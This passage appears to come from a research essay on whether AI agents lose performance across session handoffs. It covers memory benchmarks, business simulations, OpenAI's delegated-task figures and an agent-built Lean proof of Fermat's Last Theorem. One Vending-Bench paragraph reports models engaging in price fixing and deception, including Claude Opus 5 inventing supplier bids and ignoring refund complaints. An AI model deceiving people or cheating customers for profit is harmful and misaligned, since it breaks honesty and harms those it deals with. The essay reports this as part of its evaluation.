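Better notes might help with this, for example by recording why the code has a particular structure. But later stages may also be harder, and a bad design still causes problems even if the agent remembers choosing it. SlopCodeBench is a good test of what happens to a project over many sessions, but its scores are weak evidence of how much of the damage comes from the breaks between sessions. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) proposes a more direct test of notes. It gives agents a series of sessions on the same repository and measures whether their memory supplies useful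 information while leaving out what is stale or harmful.

### Simulated businesses

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) involves many more handoffs than these coding problems. An agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers, while competitors and customers' preferences change. At the start of every simulated week, the scaffold deletes the agent's record and keeps only its instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit, so a full run contains about 70 handoffs.

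Claude Fable 5 finished its best run with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. The other 13 models lost money even in their best runs. A simple program with fixed rules and no language model made $15.8 million, so none of the agents ran the company especially well.

YC-Bench is a smaller test of the same kind. It lasts one simulated year, and the agent starts with $200,000. About a third of the clients secretly increase the work required after the agent accepts a contract, and the agent has to identify them from its own failures. Over three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million. Seven of the 12 models ended below their starting capital on average.

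Both simulations keep a lot of information outside the agent's notes. An agent in CEO-Bench can query a database of orders, customers and past settings, and one in YC-Bench can look up how often it has failed each client. An agent starting a new session can therefore recover many of the facts, as it could from a code repository. Its notes mainly have to record what it learned from those facts and what it plans to do.

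Vending-Bench 2 is the best-known test of this kind. The agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests, and its score is its average bank balance over five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent has tools for notes and reminders, and the scaffold trims the agent's record to fit a limit of 69,000 tokens. That summary lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 first with $7,204, followed by GPT-5.4 with $6,144. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000.

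The balance is an unreliable measure of memory because dishonesty can increase it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessor but showed less of the price fixing and none of the deception found in earlier models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, which invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The models competed against each other in that run, so the result may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

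### From writing a note to acting on it

Some agents never write the note they need. In two-thirds of YC-Bench runs, the agent's scratchpad contained no rule to avoid any of the dishonest clients. Gemini 3 Flash made about two entries per run and accepted 12 contracts from these clients, and all 12 contracts failed. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and usually identified the dishonest clients by turn 25.

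Other agents have a record but cannot find the relevant part. In MemoryArena's soundbar task, a keyword search did not return the fact that the soundbar was compact. The agent detected that it was missing information about which soundbar it had bought, then chose an incompatible mount. The same model chose correctly when it had the full record. The result was the opposite in a travel task, where Letta's 3,000-character summary included the price of a lunch that the next booking depended on, while an agent with the full 20,000 characters overlooked it.

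An agent may ignore a correct note even when the note is in its prompt. YC-Bench puts the scratchpad into every prompt, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a rule to take one contract at a time, but it accepted four on the next turn and averaged seven at once over that run. Opus 4.6 also once accepted work from a client after writing a note to avoid that client. He, Jain and colleagues call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success, but Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its scratchpad almost as often as Opus 4.6 and went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

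Better notes would therefore help with only some of these failures. Asking agents to record more would help Gemini 3 Flash, and better search would have helped with the soundbar, but neither would help a model that doesn't follow its own rules. That weakness of the model would probably cause trouble in an uninterrupted run too, so the progress that lengthens single-run horizons may well reduce it.

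### Successive models on the same tests

Scores for successive models on the same tasks would be the most useful evidence on whether handoff loss is shrinking. Comparing those scores with horizons requires a common scale. On METR's curve, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task of fixed length by 2^β, or about 1.5 if β is 0.6, which would raise a score of 20% to about 27%. The last column of the table gives the growth in horizon that would produce each change in success rate under this relationship.

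| Test | Older and newer model | Change in score | Equivalent growth in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryArena, full record | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini | 9% to 16% | 2.8 times |
| MemoryArena, full record | Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 | 16% to 19% | 1.5 times |
| SlopCodeBench, all tests | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 9.2% to 9.7% | 1.1 times |
| SlopCodeBench, new tests only | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 17.3% to 20.9% | 1.5 times |
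| SlopCodeBench, all tests | GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.5 | 9.7% to 14.8% | 2.2 times |
| SlopCodeBench, new tests only | GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.5 | 21.9% to 28.1% | 1.7 times |
| CEO-Bench, best of three runs | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | $71,000 to $2.4 million | no conversion |
| CEO-Bench, best of three runs | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | $33,000 to $11.3 million | no conversion |
| Vending-Bench 2 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | $5,940 to $6,144 | no conversion |

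Only one generation of models has results on Momento, YC-Bench and the two takeover experiments, so these give no trend at all.

The clearest comparison is between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR's published horizon rose from about five hours to about 12, a factor of 2.4, but SlopCodeBench scores rose much less than this would predict. Opus 4.7 then did no better than Opus 4.6 on the new tests and slightly worse on all tests together. The results for OpenAI models, by contrast, roughly match METR's recent trend. GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.5 came out roughly four months apart. The trend would about double the horizon in that time, and the SlopCodeBench results imply growth of 1.7 to 2.2 times.

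Both comparisons are uncertain. The increase from 9.7% to 14.8% represents only ten more stages, and stages of the same problem are not independent. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain, and a steeper curve would reduce all the equivalent growth factors. Success on the core tests alone rose from 57.7% to 67.3% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which corresponds to a growth factor of two. The Opus models may therefore have improved faster at building the main features than at keeping a growing program free of errors.

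The two MemoryArena comparisons show progress in using a complete record, so they don't measure handoffs. He, Wang and colleagues also paired Sonnet 4.6 with the retrieval system that had worked best for GPT-5-mini. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 26%, compared with 20% for GPT-5-mini using the same system and 19% for Sonnet 4.6 using the full record. A better model can evidently make good use of selected passages from its past. But with Mem0's graph-based memory, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 11%, slightly less than GPT-5-mini did with the same memory.

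CEO-Bench is the strongest evidence that better models will solve the problem with very simple notes. Its memory is a single file, yet the best result grew more than 300-fold between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when Chen and colleagues ran them in Claude Code and Codex, which manage context in more elaborate ways, but the agents also took fewer steps there.

Reliability improved much less than profits. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each went bankrupt in two of three runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol survived for 294 days on average, compared with 401 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 each failed in one of three runs. Comparing models by their best of three runs favours those that take large risks, so the jump in profits exaggerates the improvement in steady work over many sessions.

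Forgetting may not be the main difficulty in CEO-Bench either. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, with only about seven handoffs, none of the models they tested made a profit, though early spending also had less time to pay off. The large gains could come mostly from better business decisions, with q unchanged.

Li and colleagues' comparison of notes with a full history separates these causes better, but it covers only one generation of models. GPT-5.4 loses about 10% per handoff. If sessions stay the same length, the handoff premise implies that a successor with twice its single-run horizon would lose about 5%.

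## Records of multi-day work outside benchmarks

The transfer premise holds that success on benchmarks carries over to real work. Two kinds of evidence from 2026 seem to conflict on this. According to figures published by OpenAI, agents working alone fail at most of the tasks its research staff give them that would take a person half a day. But teams of agents have translated a famous mathematical proof into a form that computers can check, a job that people expected to take years.

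### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers work that the company's research staff gave to coding agents as part of their jobs. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

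In November OpenAI published the share of tasks that agents completed with no intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI changed its method for this comparison and cautioned that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, both stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could explain the increase. Changes in delegation could also hide progress. If researchers give a better agent harder tasks of the same length, the success rate will rise less than the agent's ability.

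Success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. Success rates in the two length bands differed by 11 percentage points. Length may explain some of the difference between kinds of work, since checking on a training run can be quick.

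The interventions are hard to interpret because OpenAI's figures combine two kinds. A researcher might step in because the agent has made an avoidable mistake, or because it lacks a fact that only the researcher remembers. In the second case, the researcher supplies information that would otherwise have to come from notes. The figures do show how much success depends on help. If more than half of successes need it, an unaided success rate of 13% corresponds to an overall rate above 26%.

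These data are mainly evidence about task difficulty in general. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so many tasks that take a person eight hours probably fit into a single agent session, perhaps with some compaction. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim covers longer work, but with a person available to supply information the agent has lost.

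Figures on how much people use agents are even less informative about long tasks. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, but most researchers had several agents running at once. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that about a quarter of a sample of individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated the task lengths, and the figure counts requests whether or not the agent completed them.

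### A horizon for delegated work

METR's success curve allows OpenAI's figures to be compared with the benchmark. The midpoints of the two bands on a logarithmic scale are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The success rates at these two lengths are just enough to solve for the 50% horizon h and the slope β. They give a horizon of 2.2 hours and a slope of 0.66 for October, and a horizon of 51 minutes and a slope of 1 for March. METR found that using the same slope for all models predicted new results better, so the table also shows a fit with a single slope of 0.83 for both months.

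| | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| One slope | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months | 7 minutes | 28 minutes |

The benchmark horizon in November was roughly a working week. If that means 40 hours, it was 16 to 18 times the horizon for delegated work, so the length of the benchmark horizon is clearly not a good estimate of the length for delegated work.

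The growth rate may transfer to delegated work much better than the horizon length does. METR's November doubling time was 3.6 months, and the two estimates for delegated work are 3.5 and 5.0 months. If both horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, delegated work trails the benchmark by about four doublings, or 15 months. The benchmark horizon was a little over two hours when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. This comparison is rough because it depends on two success rates in each month and assumes the mix of tasks stayed the same.

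The 80% horizons are much less certain. They are far below the two-hour lower limit of the shorter band. Their growth since March depends almost entirely on the choice of slope, since they quadruple with one slope but rise by less than a third with separate slopes.

### Naam's comparison and the replies

Naam's November essay on the gap between benchmarks and real research uses the 80% standard. Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, into horizons on METR's scale. For matching models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. The same conversion puts the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

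Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's safety report on the same model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it also finds that some components are being automated while people remain involved. Google's and OpenAI's figures therefore support the same general picture, although the companies' tasks may differ.

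Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's trend or in the scenario *AI 2027*. Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the mess of real work.

One objection is that the conversion is indirect. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, METR's curve gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours when β is 0.6 and 10 hours when β is 1. Even in November, then, the curve would put the 80% horizon well below the 26.7 hours that Naam's conversion gives for September. Dividing METR's 4 to 10 hours by OpenAI's 12 minutes gives a ratio of 20 to 50, so 33 is plausible but 133 is probably too high.

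Some of the delegated tasks may also be impossible. METR normally knows that a person can complete its tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to implement an idea that cannot work or to use data that no longer exist. If 20% of the tasks in each band were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 80% overall. October's success rates on the possible tasks would then be 57.5% and about 44%. With separate slopes, this would raise the 50% horizon from 2.2 to 4.1 hours and the 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes. The benchmark horizon would still be about ten times as long.

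People also fail at feasible tasks. METR's human testers completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks they attempted. Without human success rates on the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate, it is hard to know how much of the shortfall is specific to agents.

The standard of success probably matters most. On the benchmark, a program checks whether the result meets the task designer's written requirements. A researcher wants work that is fit to use, and a task no longer counts as an unaided success if the researcher has to intervene even once. METR (2025) found that an agent's code very rarely passed manual review, even on 18 issues that maintainers had resolved in 1.3 hours on average. In the SWE-bench comparison, maintainers rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the tests.

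Applying that rejection rate to the benchmark shows that the standard alone could explain the gap between the predicted success rates and OpenAI's. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should succeed on 83% of tasks in the middle of the two-to-four-hour band and 76% in the middle of the longer band. If reviewers rejected half of those successes, the rates would be 42% and 38%, close to OpenAI's 46% and 35%. The rejection rate comes from older models on a different set of tasks, so the match may be a coincidence. If reviewers rejected half of the successes on tasks of every length, the agent's success rate would never reach 50%, so it would have no 50% horizon.

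A stricter standard doesn't remove Naam's concern. Employers need work they can use, and if reviewers keep rejecting half of it, the success rate can't reach 80%, however long the benchmark horizon gets. Naam's evidence is strong against reading METR's horizon as the length of job an agent can do reliably on its own. It is weaker against the forecast that success on real work will grow at a similar rate, because the 50% horizon for delegated work may have doubled almost as fast as the benchmark's.

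Naam also considers whether Anthropic is simply far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it cannot be converted into a rate of unaided success. In an outside assessment in November, METR found that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate and attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, which is one of Naam's main complaints about the company.

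### How agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians have since worked on translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed the translation in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and used about six billion output tokens.

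The agents' first attempts failed. They made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had built. The agents could then see which theorems they still had to prove and how those theorems depended on one another.

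Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a system in which the unit of work was a card containing the statement of one theorem and, once the platform had accepted it, a proof. The cards formed a shared dependency graph. Before an agent worked on a card, other agents usually checked that its statement was true, which caught several false statements early. The agent then wrote a proof, Lean checked it, and the platform marked the card as proved so that agents working on later theorems could rely on it. Each statement also had a plain-language description, which helped agents find results they could reuse.

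Each new agent got the state of the project from the graph, which DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind the platform, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The agent didn't have to trust another agent's account of what was finished, because Lean had checked the proofs. The project used six billion tokens and proved about 30,300 theorems, an average of roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem. Agents could therefore have proved most of the theorems in fairly short sessions, even though the whole project was very large.

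The agents also kept less exact notes, some of which were wrong. On the fourth day, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another found that the proof needed a much larger theorem, which the project had expected to take months. On the morning of the fifth day, the estimate in the shared plan for the rest of a major part of the argument was one to three more weeks, but the agents finished it that evening. Errors like these can send agents to the wrong task and waste tokens, though Lean will still reject a false proof.

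If each of the 29,511 theorems in the final proof required one handoff and any loss ruined the project, the handoff formula implies that the chance of loss at each handoff would have to be below about one in 43,000 for an even chance of success. The agents were far less reliable than that. They succeeded because Lean rejected bad proofs and they could try again, so most errors delayed the project without ruining it.

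Lean can't check whether a true theorem is the right one to prove, but a theorem that doesn't help won't complete the proof that was meant to use it. At the end, another program confirmed that the main theorem matched the standard statement in Mathlib, Lean's community library. Together, these checks covered the whole proof, from the basic axioms to the final statement.

People gave the agents little direction during the run. They wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. Peng sometimes set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon, and a human reviewer made comments. But mathematicians had supplied a great deal beforehand. The agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument, used Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two earlier Lean projects. They had to fill in a vast amount of detail, but they didn't have to find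 out whether the overall approach would work.

This is the clearest evidence on notes outside benchmarks. The goal stayed the same, and a better record of the project's state seems to be why it succeeded after earlier attempts failed. The comparison was uncontrolled, since Prove2Me also made Lean run faster and made earlier results easier to find. The failed attempts also contributed about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding generated boilerplate.

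### Reruns and other large proofs

A later run suggests that agents don't need a platform designed for mathematics. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced the Fermat formalization with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a Fable 5.2 formalization took 30 hours. If both describe the same run, it was almost nine times as fast as the first run but used perhaps 20 times as many agents. The improvement may therefore come more from running agents in parallel than from any one agent working for longer.

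This fits Anthropic's experience with other scaffolds, in which newer models made specialised parts unnecessary. But the agents still shared a database, so the rerun doesn't show that they could work without an external record.

Such work doesn't always need a laboratory's budget. In a smaller project, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and had the agents collaborate entirely through Prove2Me. It took them three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

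The length of a proof can also be a poor guide to how hard it is to formalize. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the proof that the list of them is complete runs to thousands of pages. A contributor to the Lean Zulip chat archive (2024) suggested that formalizing this proof in Lean should become a standard challenge for AI. The contributor thought the task would be hopeless for people because of the proof's length, but considered its arguments more elementary than the machinery behind Fermat's Last Theorem.

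If that is right, the total human time is a poor measure of how hard any one step is. An agent could work through thousands of pages without having to remember as much earlier context as a person might need for a project of that length.

### Why the two groups of results differ

The mathematical projects are individual successes that Anthropic chose to announce, while OpenAI's figures cover ordinary tasks, including failures. The proofs show that agents can sometimes complete projects far beyond METR's longest tasks, but establishing a 50% horizon would also require knowing how many similar projects failed.

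Spending might also explain part of the difference. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, the six billion tokens in the first Fermat run would cost $240,000, or about $22,000 a day. The true cost was higher, because this estimate leaves out input tokens. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agents a day in October. But the 90th percentile, which EconoTimes also reports, was $23,000 a day, so some individual researchers already use agents on a scale similar to the Fermat run.

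The more important difference is that a Lean proof records its own state and a computer can check each addition within the project. A delegated research task often lacks both properties, since experimental results may arrive days later and the files may not show what the agent expected or which alternatives it rejected. People also have to judge whether the result is worth pursuing, and OpenAI's researchers told interviewers that agents' research judgment was still poor.

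The fixed goal also matters. Fermat's Last Theorem did not change between the first day and the eleventh, and no client could add a requirement halfway through. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do. The result shows what agents can achieve when the goal is exact and the route is mostly known, so applying it to other multi-day work calls for similar caution.

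OpenAI's results by type of task fit this explanation only partly. When an agent monitors a training run, it can read the current state in the logs, and its success rate is high. But the rate is only 25% for code that serves models, even though programs can test that code too. The tests may be incomplete, or the code may have to work with large systems that the agent doesn't understand well. So keeping a record in files and being able to test the work are not enough for a high success rate. In the Fermat project, by contrast, the checks covered everything that mattered for success.

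Some ordinary work can be given more of these properties. In the clinic example, an agent that heard the owner's remark on Monday could add a test in which two patients share a phone number. If an agent then adopted the unsuitable scheduling service on Thursday, the test would fail even if nobody had read Monday's notes. But the agent would still have to recognise on Monday that the remark mattered, and some preferences, such as how the clinic's reminders should sound, are hard to express as a test.

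## Measurements that would show whether the two trends differ

Most tests of handoffs cover a single generation of models, and few separate handoff loss from ordinary mistakes. To find out whether the multi-session horizon grows as fast as the single-run horizon, researchers would need to run an experiment that varies only the breaks between sessions and repeat it on each new generation.

### The same tasks with and without breaks

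In the basic experiment, one model attempts the same tasks under four conditions, with the same total number of tokens in each.

| Condition | What a new session receives besides the files |
|---|---|
| Continuous run | there is no new session, and the agent keeps its whole record |
| Own notes | notes that the agent wrote before the break |
| Expert notes | notes that a human expert wrote from the earlier sessions' record |
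| No notes | only the original instructions |

The difference in success between the continuous run and the run with the agent's own notes shows how much the breaks reduce success overall. It can be negative if a fresh start helps more than the missing information hurts. Comparing own notes with no notes shows how much the agent's notes help. Comparing expert notes with own notes shows how much an improvement in the notes could raise success. Any remaining gap between expert notes and the continuous run comes from problems that good notes don't fix, such as an agent that reads a rule and then ignores it.

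In the clinic example, an agent without notes would probably adopt the unsuitable scheduling service on Thursday. If an agent with its own notes also adopted the service, but one with the expert's notes didn't, the problem would be how the agent wrote its notes. If an agent adopted the service despite a clear note about shared phone numbers, better notes wouldn't help.

The expert may use only what the earlier sessions found. Otherwise the notes would contain part of the solution, and the agent might do better than in the continuous run. The token budget also matters, because an agent without notes uses tokens to relearn things. When Qwen took over from itself in KC and Budathoki's experiment, it needed a median of 99 steps with the files alone and 53 with summary notes. With a tight budget, some of the slower runs would fail only because they ran out of tokens. A second set of runs with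 a generous budget would show how often that happens.

### A first matched experiment

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, ran a small version of this experiment in 56 text-based worlds with hidden rules. An agent plays a world in "lives" and scores up to five marks in each. The starting situation changes between lives, so only knowledge of the rules carries over. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Liu also tested agents with no information and agents with a note from the world's designer that stated all the rules within the same character limit.

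The table gives average marks, taken over lives five to eight for the chain and for the agent with its whole history. The last column shows the share of the single agent's learning that the chain lost.

| Model | No information | Chain of notes | Whole history | Designer's note | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
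| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

All the models did well with the designer's note, so they could use good notes, but the chains failed to produce them. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life, and for the other two it did worse.

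Liu then looked for the cause on the ten worlds where a model's loss was largest. Fresh agents that could read the full record of earlier lives did about as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not cause the loss. In another chain, each agent still received only a 300-character note, but the agent writing the note could read the record of every earlier life. This recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Most of the stronger models' loss therefore came from writing each note from the previous note instead of the full record. An agent often can't work out a rule from one life, and it leaves observations it doesn't understand out of its note.

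A test with a single handoff doesn't measure the damage from summarising summaries, so Li and colleagues' comparison of notes with a full history may understate the loss at each step of a long chain. This damage is also a reason to add a fifth condition to the basic experiment, in which the agent writes its notes with access to all the old records.

In Liu's results, GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing from handoffs on worlds that it could solve within two lives when it had its whole history, and about one mark on worlds that it solved only after the fourth life or never. The worlds where stronger models lost most were harder than the worlds where weaker models lost most. If long projects follow the same pattern, better models will keep losing performance at handoffs on tasks near the limit of their ability, and the multi-session horizon could stay at a fixed fraction of the single-run horizon.

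The puzzles are small, leave no files behind and allow only 300 characters of notes, so extrapolating from them to multi-day work is very uncertain. The closest thing to a comparison of generations is between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, which appear to be successive versions of one model. The share lost in the handover fell from 48% to 30%, but the newer model also learned less from its own history, so it had less to hand over.

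Interruptions may also hurt an agent's performance when no information is lost. *Switch-SWE* (2026) pairs an uninterrupted coding task with a version in which the agent keeps switching between it and four other unfinished tasks. Everything stays in one conversation, so the comparison measures the effect of switching without a handoff. Running the same schedules with the conversation record deleted at each switch would show how much losing the record adds to any harm from switching.

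### Separating the writer from the reader

When a newer model does better with its own notes, it may be writing better notes, reading them better, or doing the work better. Researchers could separate these explanations with a crossed design, in which an older and a newer model each write notes from the same record, and each then continues the work separately from each set. If the newer model's notes help both models more, it writes better notes. To measure reading, researchers would compare each model's results from notes with its own continuous run, because the newer model is probably better at the work itself.

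KC and Budathoki did part of this by testing three models in every pairing of first and second worker, which took 6,120 runs. When Devstral was the second worker, summary notes reduced its median number of steps by 30% if the first worker was Qwen, 23% if it was another Devstral agent and 21% if it was Gemma. But the first workers also left different code. Gemma's runs were less than a third as long as Devstral's, and far fewer of them reached a failed test and an attempted fix. The differences in step reduction therefore can't be attributed to the notes alone.

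Li and colleagues avoided this problem when testing reading by keeping the history and the handoff point fixed and changing only the model that took over. A matching test of writing would have several models write notes from the same record for the same reader.

Even then, the note writers may not have the same information. *AgentBaton* (2026) moved tasks between stronger and weaker models in both directions, at 30% and 75% of the way through a run. When a weaker model took over, the best way to pass on the context depended partly on which stronger model had started the work. One possible reason is that GPT-5.6 Sol, unlike the other two stronger models, doesn't reveal its full reasoning. An agent that writes its own notes may be able to use reasoning that other models and human experts can't see.

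### Varying the number of breaks

The most direct way to estimate handoff loss is to keep the task the same and change the number of breaks. If P₀ is the success rate without breaks and each handoff keeps everything necessary with probability q, the success rate with k breaks is

P = P₀ · q^k, so q = (P/P₀)^(1/k)

If the success rate on uninterrupted 40-hour tasks is 50% and each break multiplies it by q = 0.95, success would be 47.5% with one break, 41% with four and 32% with nine. Using more breaks would give a much more precise estimate of the loss per break. With 390 independent runs in each condition, comparing no breaks with one would give a 95% interval from below zero to about 18%, while comparing no breaks with nine would give an interval from 3% to 7%.

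Testing projects with several different numbers of breaks is better still, because each break may not lower the success rate by the same proportion. If it does, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as breaks are added. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes an evaluation in which memory became less reliable as irrelevant sessions accumulated, well before the memory store was full. If that happened here, later breaks would do more harm and the line would bend downward. The line would flatten if the important facts all came early, or if some projects needed no notes.

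More breaks mean shorter sessions, so a hazard rate that changes during a run would also affect the result. Fresh agents given the full record, as in Liu's experiment, provide a check, because their success should change with the number of breaks only if restarting itself matters.

### How many runs it would take

Telling a 50% success rate from a 40% one takes about 390 independent runs in each condition. This gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level:

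n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388 independent runs per condition. But repeated runs of the same task are not independent. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks near its horizon, the correlation between two runs of the same task would be about 0.67 if it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results. Six runs of a task would then give as much information as 1.4 independent runs. At six runs per task, each condition would need about 280 different tasks and 1,700 runs. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

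Running each task in both conditions reduces this number, because hard tasks are hard in both. KC and Budathoki's results allow a rough estimate of the reduction. When Devstral took over 181 unfinished repositories, summary notes turned failure into success in 25 cases and success into failure in eight. If breaks changed the outcome as often as the notes did, about 140 matched pairs of runs would be enough to detect a ten-point difference. A five-point difference, like the one for Qwen, would take about 400 pairs. These figures assume a different task for each pair, whereas the 181 repositories came from only 75 issues.

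Small samples can be misleading. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) compared systems that kept an agent's program variables between turns with systems that cleared them. When it repeated one condition on the same 25 tasks with the same random seeds, the average score still changed by 0.051.

### From one generation to a trend

Testing one generation of models shows only the current ratio between the two horizons, however large the sample. If the multi-session horizon is 25 hours and the single-run horizon is 40, the multi-session horizon could be growing at the same rate, growing more slowly or approaching a limit.

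If the single-run horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the multi-session horizon every seven, then in a year the first grows tenfold and the second 3.3-fold. The ratio between them therefore grows by a factor of about three, or 1.6 doublings. Single horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Measuring the change in the ratio takes four such estimates, two at each date, and if their errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of four. A threefold change would not be statistically significant. The expected change would equal the margin of error after about 15 months, and there would be an 80% chance of detecting it after 21 months.

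Matching helps here too, because an unusual choice of tasks or an error in the human completion times affects both horizons. METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than estimates for a single model, for a similar reason. The table assumes that a matched experiment can measure the ratio between one model's two horizons to within a factor of 1.5.

| Models measured over one year | Margin of error, separate estimates | Margin of error, matched estimates |
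|---|---|---|
| Two, at the start and the end | 2.0 doublings | 0.8 doublings |
| Six, evenly spaced | 1.7 doublings | 0.7 doublings |

Only the matched estimates could reliably detect a drift of 1.6 doublings within the year.

Measuring handoff loss directly might give an answer sooner. If the handoff premise is right and session length is fixed, the loss should halve when the single-run horizon doubles. To detect a drop from 5% to 2.5%, an experiment could test each of the two model generations with 390 independent runs without breaks and 390 with nine breaks. It would have about a 60% chance of detecting the change.

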